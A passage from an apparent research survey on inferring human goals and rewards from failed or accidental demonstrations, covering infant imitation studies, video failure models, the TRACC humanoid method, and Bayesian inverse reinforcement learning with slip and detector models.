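T-REX lets a person rank demonstrations by any standard, whereas Robometer's automatic labels always place an expert demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task. This ranking rests on the assumption that every failure is worse than every success.

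Suppose one person carefully carries a cup toward a shelf but trips and drops it. Another throws a cup, and it happens to land upright on the shelf. Let v be the value of getting the cup onto the shelf and c the penalty for throwing it. The careful failure is worth 0 and the lucky throw is worth v − c, so ranking the throw higher implies that c is less than v. If the cups' owner would rather lose one than have people throw them, the ranking is wrong. The model can also produce this ranking without learning c, because a reward that ignores throwing still places every success above every failure.

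How much this matters depends on the mix of recordings. Suppose ten people carry a cup and nine succeed, while another ten throw a cup and one succeeds. Pairing every success with every failure gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, a successful carry ranks above a failed throw, and in one, the successful throw ranks above the failed carry. The other 18 compare two carries or two throws. Overall, the rankings favour carrying. But people who post trick shots tend to leave out the throws that missed, so a dataset that paired trick shots with ordinary kitchen accidents would mostly teach the model that throwing is better.

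RoboReward relies on a similar assumption without using rankings. Its scoring guide is based only on the final state and assigns the top score of 5 if that state meets every requirement, so the lucky throw would get a 5.

*FIERCE* (2026) distinguishes judging an attempt that has already happened, as Robometer does, from predicting how likely a proposed action is to fail. A model that predicted the risk of failure could give the throw a lower score even when it landed. *Robometer* suggests adding a separate safety output, which would need its own labels. People could also compare some of the attempts directly, as T-REX allows, and rank a careful failure above a reckless success. This would take more human work than automatic labeling, but people would only need to check pairs in which the success looked risky.

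## Inferring the goal from videos of failed attempts

A learner can rank attempts only if it has at least two of them and an instruction that applies to both. A single video of someone dropping a cup comes with no second attempt and no instruction, so the learner has to infer what the person was trying to do. Adults do this easily, usually without noticing, and psychologists have found signs of the same ability in children too young to explain what they see.

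### Toddlers and failed attempts

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys built in his laboratory so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull, and another was a box with a recessed button and a stick for pressing it. The other three involved hanging a loop on a prong, lowering a string of beads into a cylinder, and fitting a plastic square over a peg.

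Ten children watched an adult do each of these things three times. Another ten watched him try and fail three times. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. These children never saw the finished result, and he did not show in his face or words that anything had gone wrong. A third group saw him handle the toys in other ways, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

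Children who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, compared with 38 of 50 for those who had seen it done properly. The two control groups did so in 10 and 12 trials. Eight of the ten children in the failure group succeeded with the first toy they received, so they had not needed practice.

In a second experiment, 60 more children watched either a person or a machine fail to pull the dumbbell apart. The machine had pincers that gripped the ends, pulled outwards and slipped off, much as the person's fingers did. Afterwards, 60% of the children in the person group pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% in the machine group. Meltzoff concludes that children of this age interpret people's movements in terms of goals. He leaves open whether they also attribute a mental state to the person, but reward learning only requires inferring the goal.

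*Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2002) offers a simpler explanation. A failed attempt to hang a loop on a prong brings the loop close to the prong, and a child who sees the two together may work out what to do with them without thinking about the adult. Huang and her colleagues repeated the experiment with copies of the same toys and added a group of infants who never saw anyone touch the toys. These infants saw the loop on the table, then a screen, then the loop on the prong. The table below gives the percentage of trials in which infants performed the intended act.

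| What the infants saw | Meltzoff, within 20 s | Huang and colleagues, within 20 s | Huang and colleagues, first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76 | 76 | 60 |
| Failed attempts | 80 | 54 | 32 |
| Only the start and the result | – | 48 | 26 |
| Other handling of the toys | 20 | 25 | 12 |
| No demonstration | 24 | – | – |

Infants who saw only the start and the result did about as well as those who saw failed attempts. Seeing the result helps considerably, and the failure group did not see it. But in a second experiment, Huang and colleagues showed infants only the relevant parts next to each other, with neither a finished act nor a failed attempt, and these infants also performed the act about as often as the failure group. When the researchers counted only the first thing each infant did, the failure group did not do significantly better than infants who saw the other handling.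 The first experiment had ten infants in each group, so real differences could easily have gone undetected.

Meltzoff's comparison of a person with a machine is the best evidence against the simpler explanation, because the dumbbell and the movements were nearly the same in both conditions. But he used only one toy, and children may just be more willing to join in with a person than with a machine.

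The dispute also matters for machines. A video model that outputs the right goal for a failed attempt may have used the person's movements, or it may have recognised the objects and predicted what people usually do with them. The two methods give different answers only when the person wants something unusual, which is when a reward learner most needs information from the person's movements.

### When the adult marks the accident

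The adult in Meltzoff's study gave no sign that he had failed. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) tested what infants do when an adult signals a mistake. Twenty infants watched an adult perform two-step actions that made something interesting happen. She said "There!" after some of the actions, as if she had meant them, and "Woops!" after others. The infants then copied almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones.

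"Woops!" is an accident label, and a better one than a stranger could add to a video, because it comes from the person who acted. The infants still copied roughly one accidental action for every two intentional ones, so they seem to have given accidental actions less weight rather than filtering them out. The label helped them decide which of the adult's actions to repeat. They did not have to guess an unseen goal, because they saw the result.

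The tendency may not simply strengthen with age. D'Entremont and Yazbek (2007), in *Imitation of Intentional and Accidental Actions by Children with Autism*, used a similar design and found that younger typically developing children mostly copied only the intentional action. Older ones copied both the intentional and accidental actions as often as they copied only the intentional one. Children with autism tended to copy both. Children's imitation therefore does not always show what they think the adult meant, and a robot that imitates well may likewise not have inferred the demonstrator's goal.

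### Training on the moment of failure

Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, cite this developmental research as the motivation for their video model. They argue that training only on successful actions doesn't teach a model to separate what people do from what they want, because the two differ only when an action fails.

Epstein and Vondrick trained their model on Oops! videos cut into one-second clips. A convolutional network, which captures short movements, turns each clip into a vector φ. A Transformer, which relates every item in a sequence to every other, then adjusts each vector based on the whole video. They call the resulting sequence of vectors h a trajectory.

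Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{fail}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{nsp}}.$$

Training reduces two errors: the error in classifying each clip as coming before, during or after the marked moment, and the error in judging whether the sequence is in its natural order. To create unnatural sequences, the researchers sometimes cut a video in two and swap the halves, or replace one part with footage from another video. The second task needs no human labels, and it trains the model to learn how actions normally continue.

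The model classified 77.9% of clips correctly, compared with 64.0% for the 2019 Oops! baseline and about one percentage point more than Duka and colleagues' later system. The gain over the baseline came from context, since a single second of video may not show whether someone lying on the ground is resting or has just fallen. The model was worse than the baseline at finding the moment of failure. It came within a second of the time marked by humans in 72.4% of videos, compared with 75.9% for the baseline.

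A model that can classify failures may still be unable to identify the goal. To test this, Epstein and Vondrick asked paid workers "What was the goal in this video?" and "What went wrong?" for thousands of the videos. They reduced each answer to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game" or "man spills groceries". They then froze the model and trained a simple decoder to predict these words from the model's vectors.

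On average, the decoder's first choice for each of the three words was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 30.0% with features from a Kinetics-trained network. But a decoder with random features reached 30.4%, and it named the object almost as well as the full model did (44.8% against 45.0%). Much of the score apparently comes from answers that are common throughout the dataset. The model's first choice was right on all three words only 3.3% of the time. With five guesses, the Kinetics features did slightly better, at 16.5% against 14.4%.

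These scores also mix two tasks. The right answer was the goal for clips before the accident and what went wrong for clips after it. A decoder that outputs "man spills groceries" for a clip of groceries on the floor gets full credit, but a reward learner that took this as the goal would make the error that accident labels are supposed to prevent. The prediction scores therefore do not show whether the model can recover the goal from footage of a failure, which Epstein and Vondrick test separately.

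### Correcting a failed trajectory

Their method, which they call auto-correct, asks how the vectors of a failed video would have to change for the model to classify all of it as intentional. It leaves alone the clips that already look intentional and adjusts the rest, starting from φ and looking for altered vectors φ′ that minimise

$$J = \max\!\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}^{\text{nsp}}(\phi') - \mathcal{L}^{\text{nsp}}(\phi)\big) + 2\sum_i \mathcal{L}^{\text{fail}}(\phi'_i).$$

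Here the failure loss measures how far each clip is from the "intentional" class, whatever its real label. The other term penalises φ′ if the sequence becomes less coherent, so the new ending has to follow from the beginning. At each step, every number in the adjustable vectors moves by 0.03 in the direction that lowers J. The procedure stops when the model classifies the whole video as intentional, or after 25 steps, so no number can move by more than 0.75.

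Suppose a man runs at a ball, swings his foot and falls over. Auto-correct keeps the run-up and changes the vectors for the fall. If the model has learned what usually follows such a run-up, the new vectors should resemble those for a man kicking the ball.

Researchers normally use this kind of procedure to attack a classifier, by making small changes to an image that alter the network's answer but not what the image shows. Epstein and Vondrick acknowledge the connection and treat it as useful. But it is also the obvious reason for doubt, because vectors that the model classifies as intentional need not represent the man achieving his goal, or anything a person would recognise.

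To test the correction, they ran the decoder on the failed clips before and after applying it. After correction, the decoder's top five answers included the true goal 1.6 percentage points more often and the description of the failure 3.3 points less often. The same procedure on Kinetics features changed these figures by only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Extending the pre-accident trajectory in a straight line, with the original features, changed them by 0.6 and 0.5 points. They also searched for the real clips whose vectors were closest to the corrected ones. In the examples they show, many of these clips depict people succeeding at similar actions.

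The changes are in the right direction, but small. Some of the improvement could also come from the decoder. It learned to output goals for clips that look intentional and failures for clips that don't, so making a clip look intentional should make the decoder output goals more often, including common goals unrelated to the video. A stricter test would compare the rise in the true goal with the rise in goals from other people's videos.

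A learner would also have to turn the corrected vectors into a reward, for example by scoring a robot's behaviour on how closely its vectors match them. Epstein and Vondrick did not try this.

### Finishing what the person started

*TRACK-AND-COMPLETE* (Idrees and Choi, 2026) presents TRACC, a method that uses one video of a person failing at a task to train a simulated humanoid robot to do it successfully. TRACC copies the person's movements up to a certain point and then relies on a reward for reaching the goal.

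Software reconstructs the person's movements in three dimensions and adapts them to the robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints. GPT-5 receives frames from the video and produces a description of the intended outcome, three candidate reward functions, and a window of time in which the attempt starts to go wrong. The robot imitates only the person's early movements, but GPT-5 can use frames from the whole video to infer the goal.

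The reward for copying, with e for the squared error in each aspect m of the movement, is

$$r_{\text{track}} = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m}\sum_m w_m \exp(-k_m e_m).$$

The four aspects are the robot's pose, the speed of its joints, the position of its hands and feet, and the position of its body as a whole. The weights w set how much each aspect matters, and k sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. A perfect copy earns 1. The robot first practises copying the movement starting at random points, then always from the beginning, so that it learns to deal with errors that build up.

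In the last stage, each practice run has a release time τ, drawn at random from GPT-5's window. The reward at time t is

$$r_t(\tau) = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda(\tau)\, r_{\text{track}}.$$

The task reward applies throughout. The weight λ stays at 0.5 until the last tenth of the time before τ, then falls steadily to zero and stays there. If τ is 3 seconds, λ is 0.5 until 2.7 seconds and 0.25 at 2.85 seconds. After 3 seconds the robot no longer observes the human's movements and earns reward only for the task. It is given τ in advance, so it can prepare for the change. On one task, Idrees and Choi found that two separate policies, one for copying and one for finishing, produced about twice as much jerk at the handover as this design.

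GPT-5's rewards are weighted sums of simple measurements. The reward for walking along a log gives a weight of 0.45 to progress towards the far end, 0.30 to keeping the feet on the log, 0.15 to keeping the hips high and 0.10 to staying upright, with a penalty for hovering above the log. TRACC does a short training run with each of the three candidate rewards and keeps the one that leads to the most successes.

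Idrees and Choi chose six videos from Oops! and wrote the success criteria themselves, so that GPT-5's output would not be judged by criteria GPT-5 had written. The table gives success rates in percent, with and without the human's movements.

| Task | Criterion for success | Task reward only | With copied movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | Hit it at 2 m/s or more, then stay upright | 0 | 99.3 |
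| Football | Get the ball into the goal, then stay upright | 0 | 100 |
| Backflip | Turn fully upside down, then land and stay upright | 0 | 41.7 |
| Box jump | Land both feet on the box and stay upright | 0 | 75.8 |
| Handstand | Hold the position for half a second | 0 | 56.3 |
| Log walk | Move at least 1 m along the log without falling | 0 | 100 |

The robots trained on the task reward alone hardly ever fell. They stood safely but never completed the task, because they did not discover the movements that lead to completing it. The early part of a failed attempt evidently supplied those movements.

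This comparison is weaker evidence about goal inference, because both versions used GPT-5's reward and the difference between them measures the value of the copied movements. Idrees and Choi did not test the policy with a reward written by a person, or with a reward for the wrong goal. The goals were also easy to guess. A man running towards a ball in front of a goal probably wants to score, and GPT-5 might have inferred that from the first frame alone. Giving it only that frame would match the control that Huang and colleagues used with infants. The choice of which candidate reward TRACC kept also seems to have depended on the researchers' own criteria, so some human knowledge of the goal entered the training as well as the test.

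The backflip shows that a correct goal can still lead to a poor reward. GPT-5's reward for that task gives a weight of 0.05 to turning upside down and splits the other 0.95 between approaching the landing area and landing well. A robot can therefore earn most of the reward by hopping backwards without attempting the flip, and the robot did this when the copied movements ended early. A person asked to name the goal would have said "do a backflip", and the error arose in turning that goal into reward weights.

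### Where to cut

A learner that copies the start of a failed attempt has to decide when to stop copying. Idrees and Choi define the point of no return as the last moment when the person's movements are still useful for completing the task. GPT-5's window is only a first estimate of this point. After training, they released the robot at various fixed times in the video, recorded how often it succeeded, and took the latest time with the best success rate as the measured point of no return.

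For the handstand, GPT-5 placed the window at 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, when the first signs of trouble appear, but success peaked when the robot followed the person until about 6.7 seconds. The person carried on after those first signs and got upside down with both hands on the ground, so a robot that had followed them that far only had to steady itself and hold the position. Cutting the video at the first visible sign of failure would have removed about 60% of the useful movement, including the part closest to the goal.

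Some of this gap comes from how the test defines success. A handstand only has to last half a second, so a robot that copies its way into the position has little left to do. The movement is still just as useful, and other tasks also had their best cut at some distance from the visible failure. When kicking a target, the robot could follow the person past GPT-5's window and still recover. In the backflip, success rose once the copied movement had turned the robot upside down. But in the box jump, following the person too far led the robot into the fall and sharply reduced success.

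An accident label like those in Oops! marks roughly the moment GPT-5 was looking for, when things start to go wrong. The cut in the handstand video was off by about four seconds, far more than annotators usually disagree by, so more careful labelling would not have fixed the error. The label marks when an observer can first see the problem, whereas the best cut depends on what the robot can recover from, so a more agile robot might benefit from following the person for longer.

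Measuring the best cut requires a way to recognise success, so the learner must already know the goal. The cut can be measured once GPT-5 or a person has supplied the goal, but a learner cannot use the measured cut to decide which part of the video to infer the goal from.

A learner can use different parts of a recording for copying movements and for inferring the goal. Movements after the accident may be useless to copy but still reveal what the person wanted. Looking up at the shelf after dropping a cup, or continuing to push towards a handstand after wobbling, is good evidence of the goal. For goal inference, the sensible default is to keep the whole recording and use the label to mark which outcome was not the goal. Only copying requires cutting the recording, and choosing the cut point at random from a window, as TRACC does, at least avoids relying on a single frame.

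Separating the goal from the movements also helps when the person's plan was a mistake. If a man jumps for a boat that is too far from the dock, his goal is as clear as if he had slipped at take-off. But his run-up may be part of the mistake, and TRACC would reward the robot for copying it. The robot can still depart from a bad run-up if that increases its total reward, because the task reward applies at the same time and copying adds at most half a point. None of the six experiments deliberately tested this.

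### Chosen videos and one simulated body

Idrees and Choi selected videos in which some early movement was useful and the goal was achievable in their simulator. Many Oops! clips don't meet both conditions. A person hit by a swooping bird may have been doing nothing in particular, and an attempt that goes wrong immediately contains no useful movement to copy. Six successes from a collection of more than 20,000 clips show that the approach can work, but we can't tell from them how often it would.

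All training and testing took place in simulation, with one type of robot and a separate policy for each task. The method does not yet handle fine hand movements, so it could not learn to put a cup on a shelf from a video of someone dropping one. Errors in reconstructing a person's fingers or simulating a slippery cup could matter much more than errors in the path of a kick.

An inferred goal also leaves out what the person was willing to risk for it. If a learner treated each failed attempt as evidence that its goal is worth something, the skateboarder's nine falls would add to the evidence for landing the jump. But the goal "land the jump" doesn't include how much a fall hurts, and a robot that pursued it without limit could be more reckless than the skateboarder.

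TRACC also relies on a single description of the goal. If GPT-5 describes a man as trying to cross a log when he is only testing whether it will hold his weight, all three candidate rewards will be for the wrong goal, and nothing later in training would correct the error. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can assign probability to both goals and update those probabilities on further behaviour, provided its likelihood accounts for accidents.

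## Accidents inside a noisy-rationality likelihood

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) judges each candidate reward by how probable it makes the recorded behaviour, so an accident's effect on the inferred reward depends on the likelihood function. Chan and van der Schaar use a single β for all actions in the noisy-rationality formula, as do Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With a single β, a dropped cup is treated as a rarer version of the same kind of event as a slightly roundabout route to the shelf.

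### One β for every error

Suppose someone puts a cup on a shelf 19 times and drops it once. A drop is worth 5 units less to them than a placement, and β is 2 for their deliberate choices. Under the formula, the odds against a drop are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to one, but in the recordings they are 19 to one. To fit the recordings best, β times the difference in value must be log 19, or about 2.9, instead of 10. The learner can get there by lowering β from 2 to 0.59 or by shrinking the difference in value from 5 to 1.5.

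Lowering β also weakens the evidence from every other choice. If the person prefers the left end of the shelf by half a unit, they should choose it 73% of the time at β = 2, but only 57% at β = 0.59. Shrinking the difference in value instead makes the learner underestimate how much the person minds a drop. This one choice can't show whether β or the difference in value is wrong, because only their product affects the probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that β is not identifiable without a known reward to calibrate it against.

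A better model gives slips a fixed probability. If the person's hand does one of the two things at random 5% of the time, a drop has a probability of at least 0.025, however much the person dislikes it. Under the plain formula, the true values make these 20 recordings about 415 times less probable than the best-fitting values do. With slips in the formula, the factor is 1.2, so one drop is no longer strong evidence against the true values.

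Researchers who learn rewards from people's comparisons of two options already do something similar. According to the survey, Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed that people follow the noisy-choice formula 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain the 10% figure, and fits it to data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, uses β for errors that depend on value and a separate probability for answers reversed by mistake.

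### A reliability for each action

A learner can also estimate from the behaviour itself which actions to trust. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, consider data in which most actions are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong. They replace the shared β with a separate reliability α, between 0 and 1, for each action:

$$P(a \mid s, \alpha, R) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\alpha\, Q_R(s,b))}.$$

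As with β, a value of 0 means that the action has no influence on the estimate.

The learner does not know these reliabilities and needs a prior for them. Most should be near 1, but the prior must allow for a few near 0. Zheng and colleagues write α = exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−b|γ|). This distribution has long tails and a sharp peak at γ = 0, where the action is fully reliable. An α of 0.01 requires a γ of about 2.1. With b = 1, the Laplace density there is still 12% of its peak, compared with 3% for a normal distribution with the same peak height. The long tails make it easier for the learner to assign a low reliability to an action that fits the reward very badly.

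They fit the model by expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for models with hidden quantities, which alternates two steps:

1. Holding the reward fixed, it estimates the reliability of each action. An action that looks poor under the current reward gets a low α.
2. Holding the reliabilities fixed, it estimates the reward again, with unreliable actions having little influence.

Zheng and colleagues use no labels, and neither step of their method has an exact solution. To estimate the reliabilities, they rewrite the Laplace distribution as a mixture of infinitely many normal distributions and approximate the result by sampling. To estimate the reward, they take a random walk through candidate rewards and average the ones it visits.

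Zheng and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds, where a simulated agent has to reach an exit with the lowest total penalty. Reliability averaged 0.1 in 10% of the recordings and 0.9 in the rest. The method recovered the reward more accurately than ordinary Bayesian IRL and a version with a normal prior, and it was also better at identifying the unreliable recordings. But the simulated errors followed the same formula as the model. They also used one reliability per recording instead of one per action, so they did not test whether the method can find a single slip in an otherwise good recording.

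They also used more than 3,000 taxi trips from Shenzhen, on a network of about 500 road segments, to learn what drivers try to avoid on their way to a destination. About 10% of the training trips were obvious detours or trips without a passenger. On held-out trips with passengers, the method predicted drivers' choices better than the two alternatives. It typically gave a probability of about 0.96 to the road the driver took.

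### Adding a detector's flag

Zheng and colleagues' model has to infer unreliability from the action alone. An accident detector adds a second source of evidence. Let z = 1 if the action was a slip and 0 if it was deliberate, and let d = 1 if the detector flagged it and 0 if not. The learner observes the action and the flag but not z, so it adds up the two possibilities:

$$P(a,d \mid s,R) = \sum_{z\in\{0,1\}} P(z)\,P(a \mid z,s,R)\,P(d \mid z).$$

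For a deliberate action, P(a | z, s, R) is the noisy-rationality probability, written π below. For a slip, it does not depend on the reward. Suppose that 5% of actions are slips, that a slip is equally likely to produce any of five actions, and that the detector flags 80% of slips and 10% of deliberate actions. Then

$$P(a, d{=}1 \mid s,R) = 0.05\times 0.8\times 0.2 + 0.95\times 0.1\times \pi = 0.008 + 0.095\,\pi,$$

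$$P(a, d{=}0 \mid s,R) = 0.05\times 0.2\times 0.2 + 0.95\times 0.9\times \pi = 0.002 + 0.855\,\pi.$$

In each line, the first term is the contribution from slips. Dividing it by the total gives the probability that the action was a slip. For a flagged action with π = 0.02, this is 0.008/0.0099, or 0.81.

| Probability of the action under the current reward, if deliberate | Slip, if flagged | Slip, if not flagged | Slip, with no detector |
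|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

A flag is therefore weak evidence of an accident when the action makes good sense under the current reward. The person would probably have chosen that action anyway, so the flag is probably a false alarm.

The flag also limits how much one action can change the learner's odds between two rewards. As π goes from 0 to 1, the probability of a flagged action rises only from 0.008 to 0.103, so a flagged action can change those odds by a factor of at most 13. The limit is about 430 for an unflagged action, and there is no limit under plain noisy rationality.

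All these figures assume that the chance of a flag depends only on whether the action was a slip. This is probably false for real detectors, because their false alarms will tend to be deliberate actions that look like accidents.

### Weights that change with the reward

EM also works for this model. In the first step, the learner computes the probability that each action was deliberate, given the current reward. Call this w. In the second step, only the deliberate case matters, because the probability of a slip does not depend on the reward. The new reward is the one that maximises

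$$\log P(R) + \sum_i w_i \log \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i), \qquad w_i = P(z_i = 0 \mid a_i, d_i, s_i, R_{\text{old}}).$$

This is a weighted fit, like the confidence weighting that some imitation methods use, except that the weights depend on the reward. The flagged action with π = 0.02 has a weight of 0.19. If a later estimate of the reward raises π to 0.6, the action's weight rises to 0.88.

A learner with fixed weights would use only the detector's output. With these error rates, 70% of flagged actions are deliberate, so it would give every flagged action a weight of 0.70. EM gives the same weight in its first round if it starts with all five actions equally probable, so fixed weighting amounts to stopping EM after one round. Fixed weights are too high for flagged actions that make no sense under the reward and too low for those that do. A better detector reduces the problem but doesn't remove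 it. If the detector caught 99% of slips and flagged 1% of deliberate actions, the fixed weight would be 0.16, while the EM weights for the two actions in the table would be 0.02 and 0.37.

If the first estimate of the reward is badly wrong, good actions look improbable and lose weight, and the remaining actions may then seem to confirm the estimate. Starting EM from several different rewards helps. If the number of candidate rewards is manageable, the learner can instead compute the full sum over z for each one, which gives probabilities for all of them rather than a single best guess.

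### Real preferences mistaken for slips

A model that can treat any awkward action as a slip can also treat something the person wants as a slip. Suppose someone puts a bowl on the floor for the dog one time in ten and on the shelf otherwise. They never slip, but the detector flags every floor placement and nothing else. The learner uses the error rates above, and its reward can produce any mix of the two actions.

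The best fit has the person deliberately choosing the floor only 2.4% of the time, and treats most of the floor placements as slips. If the true rate of deliberate choice is 20%, the estimate is 13%, and if it is 5%, the estimate is zero. The estimate is also zero for any other habit that always draws a flag and occurs less than about 8% of the time. More recordings do not help, because each one repeats the same error.

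The error here comes from assuming that false alarms are equally common for all deliberate actions. If the learner accounted for the fact that this detector flags every bowl on the floor, the flag would carry no information, and the estimate for the one-in-ten habit would be 9.2%. Measuring false-alarm rates for different actions requires examples of unusual but deliberate behaviour, preferably labelled by the people who did it. Without such examples, a learner could at least check where its inferred slips occur. Real slips should have varied results, so a "slip" that recurs in the same place every week may be deliberate.

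The taxi data contain a similar case. Zheng and colleagues say that drivers without passengers choose different roads because they are looking for a fare. Treating these trips as noise is reasonable when the aim is to learn how drivers reach a destination, but in a study of what drivers want from a day's work, it would leave out one of their main goals.

### Slips and bad luck

A person can also do what they intended and still have an accident. The skateboarder who falls nine times out of ten performs the jump as planned each time, and falls because the jump itself is risky.

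If the learner sees the actions and knows the risks, the falls need no label. The probability of a recording is the product of two parts:

$$P(\text{recording} \mid R) \propto \prod_t \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The last factor describes how the world responds to the action. It is the same for every reward, so it cancels when the learner compares rewards. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) leave it out of their likelihood for this reason in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A jump that ends in a fall is as much evidence as one that ends in a landing, because both show that the person chose the gamble. If landing is worth v, a fall is worth −c, and walking away is worth 0, then jumping is worth 0.1v − 0.9c. Someone who keeps jumping presumably values a landing more than nine times as much as they mind a fall.

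The calculation depends on the person's own estimate of the risk. If the skateboarder thinks they will land half the time, their choice shows only that v is greater than c. Wei and colleagues estimate the reward and the person's beliefs about the world together, and they note that a high reward is hard to distinguish from falsely optimistic beliefs. Their prior assumes that the beliefs are accurate to a degree the user sets.

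The results are much worse if the learner treats the whole course of events as the person's choice. In its original form, maximum entropy IRL makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With nine falls and one landing, the learner would conclude that a fall is worth 2.2 units more than a landing. For environments with randomness, the usual extension, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), also multiplies this by the probability of the outcome. The learner would then conclude that the skateboarder doesn't care whether they land.

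*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the error. Under this model, a person can obtain a lucky outcome by accepting a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. The penalty for a landing with a probability of 0.1 would be 2.3 units, so a skateboarder who keeps falling must not have thought landing was worth that penalty. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same problem, in which an agent assumes it can influence the world's randomness, and fixes it by holding the world's response constant and letting only the policy vary. Maximum causal entropy IRL also avoids the error.

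Video makes this harder because it shows a sequence of states and not the actions that produced them. A cup on the floor could mean that the person let go on purpose or that their grip failed. The learner then has to add up the possible actions:

$$P(s' \mid s,R) = \sum_a \pi_R(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Suppose that under some reward a person would deliberately drop an object 2% of the time, and that their grip fails 1% of the time. About a third of the drops would then be accidents, though this estimate is only as accurate as the assumed rate of grip failure. Deliberate and accidental drops may look the same in the footage, in which case an accident label adds information that the states don't contain.

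The label still doesn't show which part of the event was unintended. If the skateboarder's foot slips off the board before take-off, the movement is poor evidence of what they wanted. If they jump as planned and fall, only the outcome was unintended, and the decision to jump should still count fully as evidence. The slip-and-flag model applies the flag to the action, so with labels like those in Oops!, it could discount the jump along with the fall.

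### Failed plans

Some failures come from poor planning rather than a slip or bad luck. A person who leaves home without their keys and locks the door has carried out every movement correctly. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer goals from failures like this by modelling how far ahead people plan.

One of their tests is a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once. In one recording, an agent that wants the blue gem needs to collect two more keys but ignores them, uses its only key on the first door, and gets stuck.

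Bayesian IRL with noisy rationality infers that the red gem is the most likely goal, even after the agent has opened the door to the blue one. Using the key on that door is a terrible action for an agent that wants the blue gem, because it puts the gem permanently out of reach. After that, no action leads to any gem, so all actions are equally good under every goal and the estimate stops changing. A slip model would not solve the problem, because at best it would treat opening the door as an accident and so discard the clearest evidence of what the agent wanted.

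Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume instead that the agent searches for a plan with a limited budget, follows the partial plan it finds, and then searches again. The budget is the number of situations the agent considers, and in most of their tests it varies randomly around an average of 38. The search favours situations that seem close to the goal, but its estimate of closeness ignores locked doors. A short search therefore often leads straight to the nearest door, which makes opening it a probable action for someone who wants the blue gem.

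Their algorithm infers the goal by keeping many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, it extends only the plans that have run out or no longer fit the situation. It then gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the observation. Unlike Bayesian IRL, it does not have to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal in ten recordings, six of them with detours or failures. The algorithm's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a version of Bayesian IRL that had the recordings in advance. On a larger set of maze recordings, the algorithm ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the recording, compared with 44% for the same version of Bayesian IRL. After three quarters, Bayesian IRL was slightly ahead, with 80% against 74%. The suboptimal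 recordings in this set came from the same planning model that the algorithm assumes, which favoured the algorithm. On mazes that five people had played, the algorithm was right 79% of the time after three quarters of the recording.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) add slips to this model. With a small probability, the agent takes a random action instead of the planned one. The researchers compared the model's estimates with people's judgments in the maze and in a puzzle where the agent spells words with blocks. In the puzzle, the agent could also briefly confuse its goal with a misspelling. The correlations were 0.87 and 0.86, higher than for noisy rationality or for versions that left out one kind of error.

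The best fit in the maze had a slip rate of 5%. Noisy rationality without a planning model fitted best at a β of 0.125, the lowest value tested. At that value, a step away from the goal is 78% as probable as a step towards it. But when the only errors were a few false steps that the agent soon corrected, noisy rationality matched people's judgments slightly better than the full model. A single β may be good enough for small slips like these.

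The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. Alanqary and colleagues describe someone who leaves the house and turns back for their keys. If they turn back after one step, the error looks like a mistaken action, but if they get as far as the bus stop, a mistaken plan is more likely. When the researchers asked participants to describe the errors they had seen, the participants correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time, so separate labels for the two may be hard to collect reliably. A model that sums over both possibilities doesn't need such labels, but the models in these two papers need a short list of possible goals and an exact description of what every action does, and a video of someone dropping a cup doesn't provide either.

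## One example under every treatment

Suppose a learner has ten clips of a person carrying a cup. Six end with the cup on a table, two with it on a high shelf, and two with it on the floor. In both floor clips, the person was trying to put the cup on the shelf. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The crudest learner looks only at where the cup ends up, and assumes that the probability of an outcome o grows exponentially with its reward:

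$$P(o) = \frac{\exp R(o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp R(o')}.$$

This is noisy rationality with β = 1 and outcomes in place of actions. The best-fitting rewards reproduce the observed proportions, so the gap between two outcomes' rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of their counts. Only the gaps affect the probabilities, so one reward in the table can be set to 0.

### No labels, and no floor clips

Without labels, the table's reward is higher than the shelf's by ln(6/2), or 1.10, and the floor's reward equals the shelf's. A robot with this reward would have no reason to keep hold of a cup on the way to the shelf.

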